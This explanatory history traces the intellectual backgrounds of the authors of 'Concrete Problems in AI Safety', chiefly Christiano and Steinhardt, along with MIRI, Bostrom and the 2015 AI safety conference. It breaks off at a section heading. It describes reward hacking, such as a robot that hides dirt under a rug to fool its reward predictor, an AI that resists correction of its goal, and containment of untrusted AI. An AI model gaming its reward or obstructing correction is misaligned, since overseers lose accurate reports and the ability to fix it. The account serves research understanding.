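# Intellectual backgrounds of the authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

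## What was the paper, and what was being said about AI risk before it?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, a machine learning research team at Google. Jacob Steinhardt listed his affiliation as Stanford University, Paul Christiano as UC Berkeley, and John Schulman as OpenAI, a laboratory that had opened only in 2015. Amodei and Olah are listed first and marked as equal contributors.

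"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, when the public argument about AI risk was mostly about machines far more intelligent than people. Some of its six authors had been talking for years with the people who started that argument, but the paper is largely about a robot that cleans an office.

### The five problems

An accident, in the authors' sense, is unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from a poorly designed AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely specified, and the system did something harmful that the designer did not expect. The cleaning robot is fictional, and the authors use it to show five ways this can happen:

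- Negative side effects: a robot that earns reward only for getting its job done may knock over a vase because the straight path is faster.
- Reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention: a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a few checks.
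- Safe exploration: a robot that learns by trying things should experiment with mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use: habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function, the formal measure that a learning system maximises or minimises in training, so the harm would remain even with perfect learning and infinite data. Scalable oversight covers cases where the designer has the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but doing so often is impractical. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would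 behave well, but real systems act on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too crude for the job.

Their treatment of side effects gives a fair idea of how they work. The crudest way to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings is to measure the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the world, $s_i$, and the state at the start, $s_0$. A robot with that penalty would resist every change, including those caused by nature or other people. So the authors suggest penalising only the difference between the future that follows from the robot's plan and the one that would follow if the robot stood still. But standing still can do damage if the robot is carrying a heavy box, so they also suggest starting from a policy that is known to be safe, if clumsy, and improving on that. Even then, the penalty depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan,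 for example, can be described as either a constant environment or one that is always changing.

All of this is preliminary, as the authors acknowledge. They review at length the sizable machine learning literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. Much less had been written about side effects and reward hacking, and for these they offer broad ideas that they had not fully worked out. For every problem they suggest experiments that a laboratory could have tried in 2016, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it can detect when it is likely to transcribe noisy or accented speech wrongly.

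"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave three reasons to expect accidents to matter more over time. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from a numerical reward, was becoming more promising. Environments were growing more complex. Finally, systems that control an industrial process can do harm that nobody is in a position to catch, which is rarely true of systems that only make recommendations.

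### MIRI, LessWrong and effective altruism

The worry that AI far more capable than today's could escape human control or pursue goals harmful to humanity is nearly as old as the computer. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote that a machine clever enough to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Organisations formed much later. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and its first stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*). After selling its conference to Singularity University, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute so that people would not confuse it with the university (MIRI, 2013).

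By then the institute had moved towards mathematics. Its later mission, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to develop formal tools for designing and analysing general-purpose AI. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection (roughly, how a system can reason about itself). MIRI (2013) lists Yudkowsky, two people from Google, and Paul Christiano as the four participants. This work was very different from research on the neural networks that were then beginning to transform speech and image recognition.

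Yudkowsky also wrote for a general audience. His posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, led to LessWrong, a website largely about reasoning well and the risks of AI. The rationalist community formed around the site, and many of its members also took part in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The movement mattered to AI research partly because it had money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and whose leaders included Holden Karnofsky, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. Both Amodei and Steinhardt advised it.

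These groups did not always agree. MIRI described Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt as effective altruists, but all three thought MIRI's strategy was often bad.

### "Superintelligence" and its critics

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, brought the worry about AI to a wide public. Davis (2014) summarises the book's argument in a sceptical review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Sooner or later, the argument goes, an AI will probably reach human intelligence. Within a few years, or possibly hours, it will be immensely more intelligent than any human, and there is then a serious danger that it will dominate the world. It could do so without meaning any harm. For example, an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might seize every resource it could reach to build more computers for the task.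 Asking an AI for exactly one million paperclips would not remove the danger, because it could make them and then use up the universe checking its count.

In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that there had been many mischaracterisations of what Bostrom wrote. The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes Musk's tweet that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

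Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the first chapters of Bostrom's book were very good and most of the rest was badly flawed. He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and assumes that power grows with it. Davis argued that a machine that runs ten times as fast can do only what a slower one could do in ten times the time. He also thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, because a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he did not see why getting it to comply would then be hard. He proposed naming some admirable people, now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

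Davis's point about ethics looks like the weakest of these. It treats knowing what people value as the same thing as acting on it, and Bostrom was mostly worried about the gap between the two. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI replied that Davis had attacked stronger claims than Bostrom made, since Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or that building it would be easy. Davis did call general AI potentially dangerous, and he had no objection to rules that would stop research well short of human intelligence.

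Neil Lawrence published a different complaint two months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), he wrote that machine learning had become "the new AI" in the public mind, so readers took Bostrom's book to be about machine learning, whether or not the philosopher meant it that way, and quoted it as gospel. Amodei and colleagues cite both Davis and Lawrence in their introduction as critics who had found the talk of extreme scenarios speculative and imprecise.

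### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's money

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought together people worried about AI and people building it at a conference in San Juan. The conference's organising committee included founders of the AI company DeepMind, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The programme, given in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), ranged from jobs and the law to a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom and Musk among the speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel.

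Christiano and Steinhardt are both in the group photograph. The other four authors appear in neither the photograph nor the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*. The photograph also shows Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and five other people whom the authors thanked in 2016 for comments or discussions. The organisers kept the press out and allowed nobody to share another person's statements without permission, so there is less record of what people said than of who attended.

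An open letter followed within days. Over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and closed by saying that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the text and the main signatories, including Christiano, Steinhardt, Yudkowsky and three of the best-known figures in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter had to be mild for all of them to sign it, and it did not mention superintelligence.

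The research agenda attached to it, which has the same title, was more specific. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided it into short-term and long-term priorities and, for the computer science, into four questions:

| Heading | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? |

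In discussing validity, Russell and colleagues repeat an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Amodei and colleagues would call this reward hacking. They cite the agenda but note that it covers accidents more briefly than they do. The agenda's long-term half moves further from ordinary engineering, to problems such as how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times. Russell and colleagues defended such work by comparing it to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of fire is not negligible.

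On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme that the Future of Life Institute would run, most of it for technical research (CSER 2015). *Superintelligence* was part of his motive, according to *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a notice on the effective altruists' forum. The institute chose 37 projects, and Open Philanthropy added funds, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. One of the institute's grants supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems*. Musk's donation therefore links Bostrom's book fairly directly to the paper, but this explains only how one author was funded and doesn't show what any of them believed.

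### The machine learning researchers who were not worried

In a widely quoted remark from 2015, Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the interview, now on the web as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he granted that Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years. He was still using the comparison in March 2016, when Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he was unconcerned about killer robots but quite concerned about jobs. His reason, given in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, was that the technology was still very limited.

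Scott Alexander, a blogger in the rationalist community, complained in his Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that journalists kept going back to the same few sceptics, usually Ng and LeCun. He answered with a list of prominent researchers who took the risk seriously, including Russell, Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning. Since Alexander picked people for their strong statements, his list cannot show how common the view was. More usefully, he observed that the sceptics mostly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be idiotic, and he agreed with both points.

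People in 2015 disagreed less about whether advanced AI could be dangerous than about whether anyone could do useful work on the danger yet. LeCun, after all, had signed the open letter. Ng complained that such work was unproductive. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed feasible experiments, which is at least the right kind of answer to that complaint, whether or not its six authors intended it as one.

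### How anyone can know what the authors had in mind

Steinhardt, a coauthor, published an essay on short-term and long-term AI safety problems in June 2015. Christiano, another coauthor, was writing a series of posts at the time that he called "AI Control", his early name for building AI that does what its operators want. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the essay and the posts as inspiration for parts of it.

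On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page transcript. Karnofsky opens the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, by admitting how often he, Amodei and Steinhardt complained to one another about what MIRI was doing. MIRI edited and paraphrased the text, partly for privacy, so the wording is not always the speaker's own.

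Notes like these also have to be read with the participants in mind. In January 2014, according to MIRI (2014), Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that to motivate AI safety he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems. *Concrete Problems* took a similar approach two and a half years later. But Steinhardt was giving advice on how to reach other researchers, so the remark doesn't show whether he thought bad engineering was the real danger or only the best way to open the conversation.

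The paper's citations and acknowledgements are stronger evidence of contact with people and ideas than of their influence. Researchers cite work because they learned from it, but also to be polite or to distinguish their own work from it, and with six authors it is seldom clear who added a reference. All six also had to agree on the text, which was written for machine learning researchers who might well have shared Ng's view.

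Later interviews and profiles often contain the plainest statements of motive, but they are also the most likely to be shaped by hindsight. Amodei went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Christiano the Alignment Research Center, both in 2021, and people who lead organisations have reasons to tell their early history in a particular way. An author can also sincerely give different accounts in 2014, in 2016 and years later, because the audience and the field have changed. Where accounts conflict, the older document is usually more reliable about the earlier years.

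The evidence also varies widely between authors. Christiano was at the MIRI workshop, Amodei and Steinhardt were at the strategy meeting, and Christiano and Steinhardt went to Puerto Rico. Olah, Schulman and Mané appear in none of these records. Any account of their backgrounds therefore has to rely much more on their published research and later statements, though their absence does not show that they were uninterested.

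## How did Paul Christiano come to AI safety?

Christiano came to AI safety as a mathematician and was posting about dangerous AI on LessWrong as an undergraduate. In 2012 and 2013 he worked on logic with Yudkowsky and others around MIRI. By 2015 he was writing mostly about how to train and supervise learning systems, and *Concrete Problems* draws heavily on that later work in its treatment of scalable oversight.

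### Olympiads, algorithms and quantum money

In 2008 Christiano won a silver medal for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for secondary-school students. He then studied mathematics at MIT, where he and four co-authors found a faster way to approximate the maximum flow through a network, the most traffic that can pass from one point to another without overloading any link. He also worked with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist there, on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that anyone can check but nobody can feasibly copy. Aaronson described him as a former MIT undergraduate and his collaborator on that project in an October 2013 blog post, *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*.

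Christiano went from MIT to Berkeley for a doctorate in theoretical computer science. His field was learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. He later told TIME that his natural advantage was in theoretical research. He was still a student when he worked on *Concrete Problems*. He finished his doctorate in 2017, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

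Christiano's research in theoretical computer science was not about AI risk, but it makes his work with MIRI less surprising. Theoretical computer scientists prove what algorithms can and cannot do, often for machines that nobody has built yet. Quantum money, for example, needed hardware that did not exist, and MIRI was likewise asking for proofs about AI systems that had not been built.

### LessWrong and the problem of what to ask for

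Christiano was writing on LessWrong by December 2010. In a post called "Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI", he asked how people could get something useful out of an AI they did not trust. His answer relied on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI would run encrypted, so it could not influence anyone through a side channel. The box would release only a new AI that had passed an automatic check for friendliness, which he assumed somebody had already worked out how to do.

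In a 2018 interview, Christiano gave a utilitarian reason for working on AI safety. Future populations could be enormous, so he looked for things about the present that would still matter in the very long run. He named extinction and the question of which values end up steering civilisation, and he thought a botched handover from people to AI systems was the most likely way to get those values permanently wrong. Hindsight may have made this reasoning neater, though his early posts are consistent with it. He also told TIME that in 2012 it made sense for alignment to interest only people who were obsessed with humanity's long-term future or unusually excited about AI. By his own account, he was at least in the first group.

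Christiano also had ties to the rationalist community offline. According to Filan, he co-founded the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, a mathematics camp for high-school students.

On 21 April 2012, Christiano took up the question of what goal anyone could safely give a very powerful AI, which the encrypted box had left open. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) formalizes an approach called indirect normativity instead of trying to list human values. According to the effective altruism wiki entry *Indirect normativity*, this approach specifies an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

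Christiano's version starts with a mathematical description of one person's mind, inferred from data about them. It then defines an imaginary setting in which the person has an extremely powerful computer and as much time to think as they like, and at the end writes down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AI's goal is to maximise the function the person would have written. The imaginary setting would be impossible to run, but the AI only has to make good guesses about the result, as a mathematician can estimate a sum too long to calculate.

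Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. That is a low standard, and his belief that nobody else had met it suggests how undeveloped the subject was in 2012. The essay also describes only a goal for an AI of unlimited ability, not how to train a real system to pursue it.

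### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Christiano brought an idea about probability and self-reference to MIRI's November 2012 workshop. The participants met in Berkeley from the 11th to the 17th, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), and spent much of the week finding reasons why successive versions of the idea would fail. According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), the idea was Christiano's and a series of workshops developed it. The resulting paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", has four authors, whom MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) lists as Christiano of UC Berkeley, Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

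The obstacle they were trying to get round is a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Take a formal language rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Since Kurt Gödel, logicians have known how to give every sentence $\varphi$ in such a language a code number, $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$, so that sentences about numbers can also be about sentences. It would be natural to add a predicate $\text{True}$ that holds of exactly the true sentences:

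$$\varphi \Leftrightarrow \text{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner).$$

But Gödel's methods also produce a sentence $G$ that amounts to "this sentence is not true", so that $G \Leftrightarrow \neg\text{True}(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$. This makes $G$ true if and only if it is not true, so no consistent language of this kind can contain its own truth predicate.

Logicians had two standard ways of dealing with this. They could discuss truth in one language only from within a richer language, which in turn needs a richer one, and so on. Or they could let some sentences be neither true nor false. According to the extract in MIRI's announcement, the second approach leaves too much undefined. Losing a few paradoxes would be tolerable, but many sensible statements about a system's own reasoning also become undefined, and there is no way to test within the language which sentences these are.

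Christiano and his co-authors used probabilities instead. Their function $\mathbb{P}$ gives each sentence a number and must be coherent. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's guide to the draft, explains coherence through models. A model is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. A coherent $\mathbb{P}$ spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible models, and $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is the weight of the models in which $\varphi$ is true. Contradictions therefore get 0 and logical truths get 1.

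Next they add a symbol $P$ to the language, so that it has sentences about probabilities. Nothing so far makes $P$ refer to the right thing. $\mathbb{P}$ could give some sentence probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the statement that it does so. What one would like is a reflection principle: for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

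Under this principle, the probability of $\varphi$ lies between $a$ and $b$ exactly when the system is certain that it does. But this leads to a version of the liar paradox. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 1". If $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$, then by the principle the system is certain that $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$. This is just $G$, so $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$. If $\mathbb{P}(G) = 1$, then the system is certain that $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$, so by the principle $\mathbb{P}(G) < 1$. Both cases are contradictions.

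The way out is to keep only one direction of the arrow:

$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

This weakens the principle only slightly. The system can still determine each of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 0.4". If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to $\mathbb{P}(G)$ being below 0.4, which is what $G$ states, so $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would have to be 1. If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to $\mathbb{P}(G)$ being above 0.4, which makes $G$ false, so $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would have to be 0. The only value left is exactly 0.4. This avoids the paradox because the system is slightly uncertain about the value. It assigns probability 1 to the value being between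 0.3999 and 0.4001, but only 0.4 to its being slightly below 0.4 and 0.6 to its not being below.

The theorem is that a coherent $\mathbb{P}$ with this property exists for any consistent starting theory, including the set theory on which most mathematics rests. The proof, in the outline that the *Walkthrough* gives, runs as follows:

1. Take the set $A$ of all coherent probability functions that give the starting theory probability 1. It is not empty, any weighted average of two members is also a member, and it is compact, which roughly means that sequences cannot wander out of it.
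2. For each $\mathbb{P}$ in $A$, write down all the true statements of the form "the probability of $\varphi$ is between $a$ and $b$". Let $f(\mathbb{P})$ be the set of functions in $A$ that are certain of every statement on that list.
3. Show that $f$ meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem then guarantees that some $\mathbb{P}$ belongs to its own $f(\mathbb{P})$.

A function $\mathbb{P}$ that belongs to its own $f(\mathbb{P})$ satisfies the weakened principle, because it assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places one of its own probabilities within a given margin, however small.

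The proof gives no method for computing such a function. A $\mathbb{P}$ that satisfies the principle also cannot be certain of the general statement that it does, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. Christiano later worked with others on a version that would give its own reflection principle at least some positive probability and could then build on it. That failed too, and a post that grew out of the work is titled *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*.

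### What MIRI wanted it for

MIRI saw a practical use for this. An AI that rewrites its own program or builds a successor should first check that the new version will reason well. If it checks by formal proof, it faces a problem related to Tarski's, because a consistent mathematical system can generally prove the soundness only of weaker systems. Each AI could then fully verify only a weaker successor, which would hinder self-improvement. A system that could represent the reliability of its own beliefs, even with a tiny error, seemed a possible way around this.

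The theorem did not settle how a program could trust another of equal strength. Yudkowsky spoke about this problem at MIT on 17 October 2013, two days after Christiano presented the probability result at Harvard. According to Aaronson, who hosted the MIT talk, Yudkowsky described some "hacks" that might allow such trust but considered the problem unsolved. Aaronson also noticed that Yudkowsky never told the audience of more than 200 that he cared about these puzzles because he thought the fate of the universe might depend on them. The audience enjoyed the logic anyway. The talk is a fair illustration of how someone could work on MIRI's problems at the time out of interest in the mathematics, fear of what AI might do, or both.

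The other half of the talk came from a second paper, which Christiano wrote with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and three others. A draft dates from May 2013. The paper is about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, because a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that the proof exists.

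Christiano's formal position at MIRI is unclear. At the October 2013 strategy meeting, Karnofsky went through who was doing what and asked, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, "What exactly is Paul doing?" Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, replied that Christiano had been developing his probabilistic metamathematics further. Muehlhauser thus counted this as MIRI work, even though the paper lists Christiano's affiliation as Berkeley. A reader's post from the following year, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, calls Christiano and his co-authors MIRI "associates", but two of the co-authors worked at Google, so the word can't mean much more than that they collaborated, and it doesn't show whether MIRI paid him.

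### From proofs to training

In 2014 and 2015 Christiano's essays changed subject. In "The Steering Problem", he asked whether a programmer who had human-level abilities, such as prediction and planning, available only as black boxes could write a program as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. The programmer could use these black boxes but not look inside them, which is roughly the case with a neural network. The question therefore allowed for AI that came out of ordinary machine learning, which the work on logic had mostly passed over.

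"Approval-directed agents" was his most developed answer. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than pursuing a goal. An AI that pursues a goal its designers got slightly wrong has a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, because the correction would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. An approval-directed agent has no such reason, as long as the overseer would disapprove of being obstructed. Designers could also train one with techniques that already existed, by collecting ratings and teaching a system to predict them.

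The obvious worry is that an agent that understands the situation better than its overseer will reject clever actions that look bad to the overseer and take harmful ones that look good. Christiano replied that the overseer need not judge alone, because agents that are already trustworthy could help evaluate the next, more capable ones. This depends on the help staying honest at every step, and the essays did not prove that it would.

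He collected these pieces on his "AI Control" blog, described as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". In several, he explained why he had come to see less value in the problems MIRI was working on. In an essay on stable self-improvement that mentions MIRI, he agreed that an agent's reasoning about itself raises open philosophical questions but doubted that they were especially important for safety. He argued that a reasoner as good as a human would treat self-modification as one more decision under uncertainty about mathematics. Researchers would then probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could leave it to the AI once they had built it.

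Christiano made a similar argument about decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, which was another of MIRI's main interests. In *Indirect decision theory*, he accepted that a better theory might help explain how a system's overall behaviour emerges from a mixture of rules of thumb and goal-seeking parts. He considered this the best reason to study the subject, but still found the case for doing so "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed". He thought people might be able to leave decision theory to an AI as well.

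Both arguments have the same weakness. Leaving a problem to an AI is safe only if the AI is trying to solve it the way its builders would want, so neither argument will reassure someone who thinks that muddled foundations will produce a badly motivated AI. Christiano's position makes most sense if you think, as he seems to have thought, that motivation is the hard part and that you can make progress on it without settling the foundations first. That was a disagreement about priorities, and he went on collaborating with people from MIRI's circle. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Herreshoff, his co-author on the truth paper, for discussions and comments.

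### Ten thousand episodes and a hundred rewards

The clearest evidence that these essays influenced *Concrete Problems* is a footnote in which Amodei and colleagues say that their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them. They don't say which one, but the essay is on the "AI Control" blog, which their bibliography lists under Christiano.

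In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward throughout training. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, it sees the reward in only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), or at a small fraction of the steps within them, but it still has to do well in every episode. This is worth studying because the reward people care about may take a lot of time or effort to measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of how happy a user would be with an office after spending a few hours looking at it in detail. The idea recognisably descends from the 2012 essay, but it replaces what a person would conclude after unlimited thought with what they would conclude after an afternoon, which a laboratory can collect.

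A cleaning robot might go through 10,000 training episodes, each starting with ten pieces of rubbish in a room. The true reward $r$ is the number of pieces the robot actually removes. To measure $r$, an inspector has to spend two hours per episode looking behind and under everything. Inspecting every episode would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, while inspecting 100 would take 200 hours, or about five weeks.

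The simplest method is to train on the 100 inspected episodes and throw the other 9,900 away. It works, but very slowly, because the robot learns nothing from 99 per cent of its experience. A better method is to train a second model, a reward predictor, that guesses the inspector's verdict from something cheap. Let $v$ be the number of pieces of rubbish that the robot's camera can see at the end. Early in training the robot is clumsy and simply leaves things where they are, so in the inspected episodes the inspector's count matches the camera's, and the predictor learns

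$$\hat{r} = 10 - v.$$

Now every episode has a reward, with 100 measured and 9,900 estimated. If the robot clears six pieces and leaves four in plain view, the predictor correctly estimates 6 without an inspector's visit. The designer can also give less weight to uncertain estimates. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was eminently feasible because many reinforcement learning methods already trained something close to a reward predictor, and they cited a paper by their co-author Schulman as an example.

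Then the robot discovers that it can hide dirt under the rug. It removes two pieces and sweeps the other eight underneath. The camera detects no dirt, so $v = 0$ and the estimate is 10, while the true reward is 2. Removing seven pieces and hiding none gets an estimate of only 7. Training on the estimates therefore pushes the robot towards using the rug, which each time raises the estimate by three points and lowers the true reward by five. The predictor was accurate on the episodes it learned from, but the robot's behaviour changed, and visible dirt was no longer a reliable measure of real dirt.

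The outcome depends on when the inspections take place. If the inspector used up all 100 at the start, nobody ever corrects the predictor. If they are spread at random over training, each episode has a 1 in 100 chance of a visit, and there is about a 63 per cent chance that the inspector catches at least one of the first hundred episodes with rubbish under the rug. The inspector then gives that episode a 2 when the prediction was 10, a large error that the predictor can learn from.

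But the predictor can learn this only if it has enough information. Suppose it gets only the camera's count, and half of the spotless-looking rooms the inspector visits are clean while half have eight pieces under the rug. Its best single guess for a spotless room's score is then 6. A room with one piece still showing would get 9, so the robot would score higher by leaving one piece in view than by finishing the job. To do better, the predictor needs more inputs, such as footage of the robot lifting the rug. But in their discussion of reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward function with many inputs may have absurdly high values somewhere, and an agent seeking reward is well placed to find them.

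"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more optimistic than the example of hiding a mess under the rug might suggest. It argues that an agent whose real reward is reliable but rarely visible has an incentive to be open, because it wants the more easily available signals to show how well it is doing. Hiding a mess would make those signals useless, so a good learner would avoid it. The paper calls the rare, reliable signal the "true approval metric", which sounds a lot like Christiano. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on an inspector who looks under the rug. If the inspector only glances around the room and writes down 10, the true reward is wrong too, and better prediction won't help. Approval-directed agents have the same problem when the overseer can't tell a good action from a bad one.

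Amodei and colleagues also describe an active version, in which the agent chooses which episodes to see rewards for. A sensible robot would ask about the first spotless room rather than the fiftieth messy one. As a first experiment, they propose Atari games in which the agent gets only a few direct rewards and has to work out that the score on the screen predicts them. The experimenter could then make the task harder by letting the agent change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would recreate the problem from the rug example in a form simple enough for a graduate student to program.

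Amodei and colleagues cite a 2014 robotics paper that had trained a reward model from human feedback. Christiano told TIME that people, especially in robotics, had already been working on learning reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. In the same interview, he called learning from human judgements an early and natural step towards a plausible solution to alignment. His contribution to the 2016 paper was mainly a reason to care about this method, rather than a new algorithm. If people don't have time to check most of the work of the systems they supervise, those systems have to learn a lot from the few checks people do make.

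### The grant

In their acknowledgements, Amodei and colleagues list Christiano's Future of Life Institute grant (number 2015-143898) and say that he did a minority of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI.

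## How did Jacob Steinhardt come to AI safety?

Steinhardt was a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford when *Concrete Problems* came out. He had helped found a summer school with Christiano, spent three weeks at a MIRI workshop, and argued with Yudkowsky on LessWrong about statistics. He thought the long-term worry about AI was serious but doubted much of MIRI's research. Much of his own work was about what guarantees are possible when little is known about the conditions a system will face, and this seems to be his main contribution to the paper's discussion of distributional shift.

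### Keeping a robot in bounds

Steinhardt was an undergraduate at MIT and won a Hertz Fellowship in 2012, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. That year he and Russ Tedrake, an MIT roboticist, published "Finite-time regional verification of stochastic non-linear systems". Such verification means proving that a machine subject to random disturbances will probably stay inside a safe region for a given length of time.

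A standard way to do this is to give every state of the machine, say a drone, a danger score. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the drone has left the safe region. Suppose the designer can prove that the expected score rises by at most $c$ at each step. If the drone starts with a score of $s_0$, then

$$\Pr(\text{it leaves within } T \text{ steps}) \le s_0 + cT.$$

If the score starts at 0.01 and is expected to rise by at most 0.0001 per step, the chance of leaving within 100 steps is at most 2 per cent. The designer gets this guarantee without predicting the drone's path, though it weakens as the flight gets longer.

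Amodei and colleagues cite Steinhardt's paper with Tedrake in their discussion of safe exploration. They suggest, among other things, letting an agent experiment freely wherever even its worst mistake would be recoverable. When a quadcopter is high above the ground, for example, a person has time to take over. They say only that this idea "seems related" to regional verification, so the earlier paper had little influence on it.

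Steinhardt then did his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Near the end of his doctorate, after *Concrete Problems*, he wrote in *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)* that his main interest was machine learning algorithms that are "reliable and easy for humans to reason about". This also fits his work before the paper.

### A workshop, a summer school and some advice

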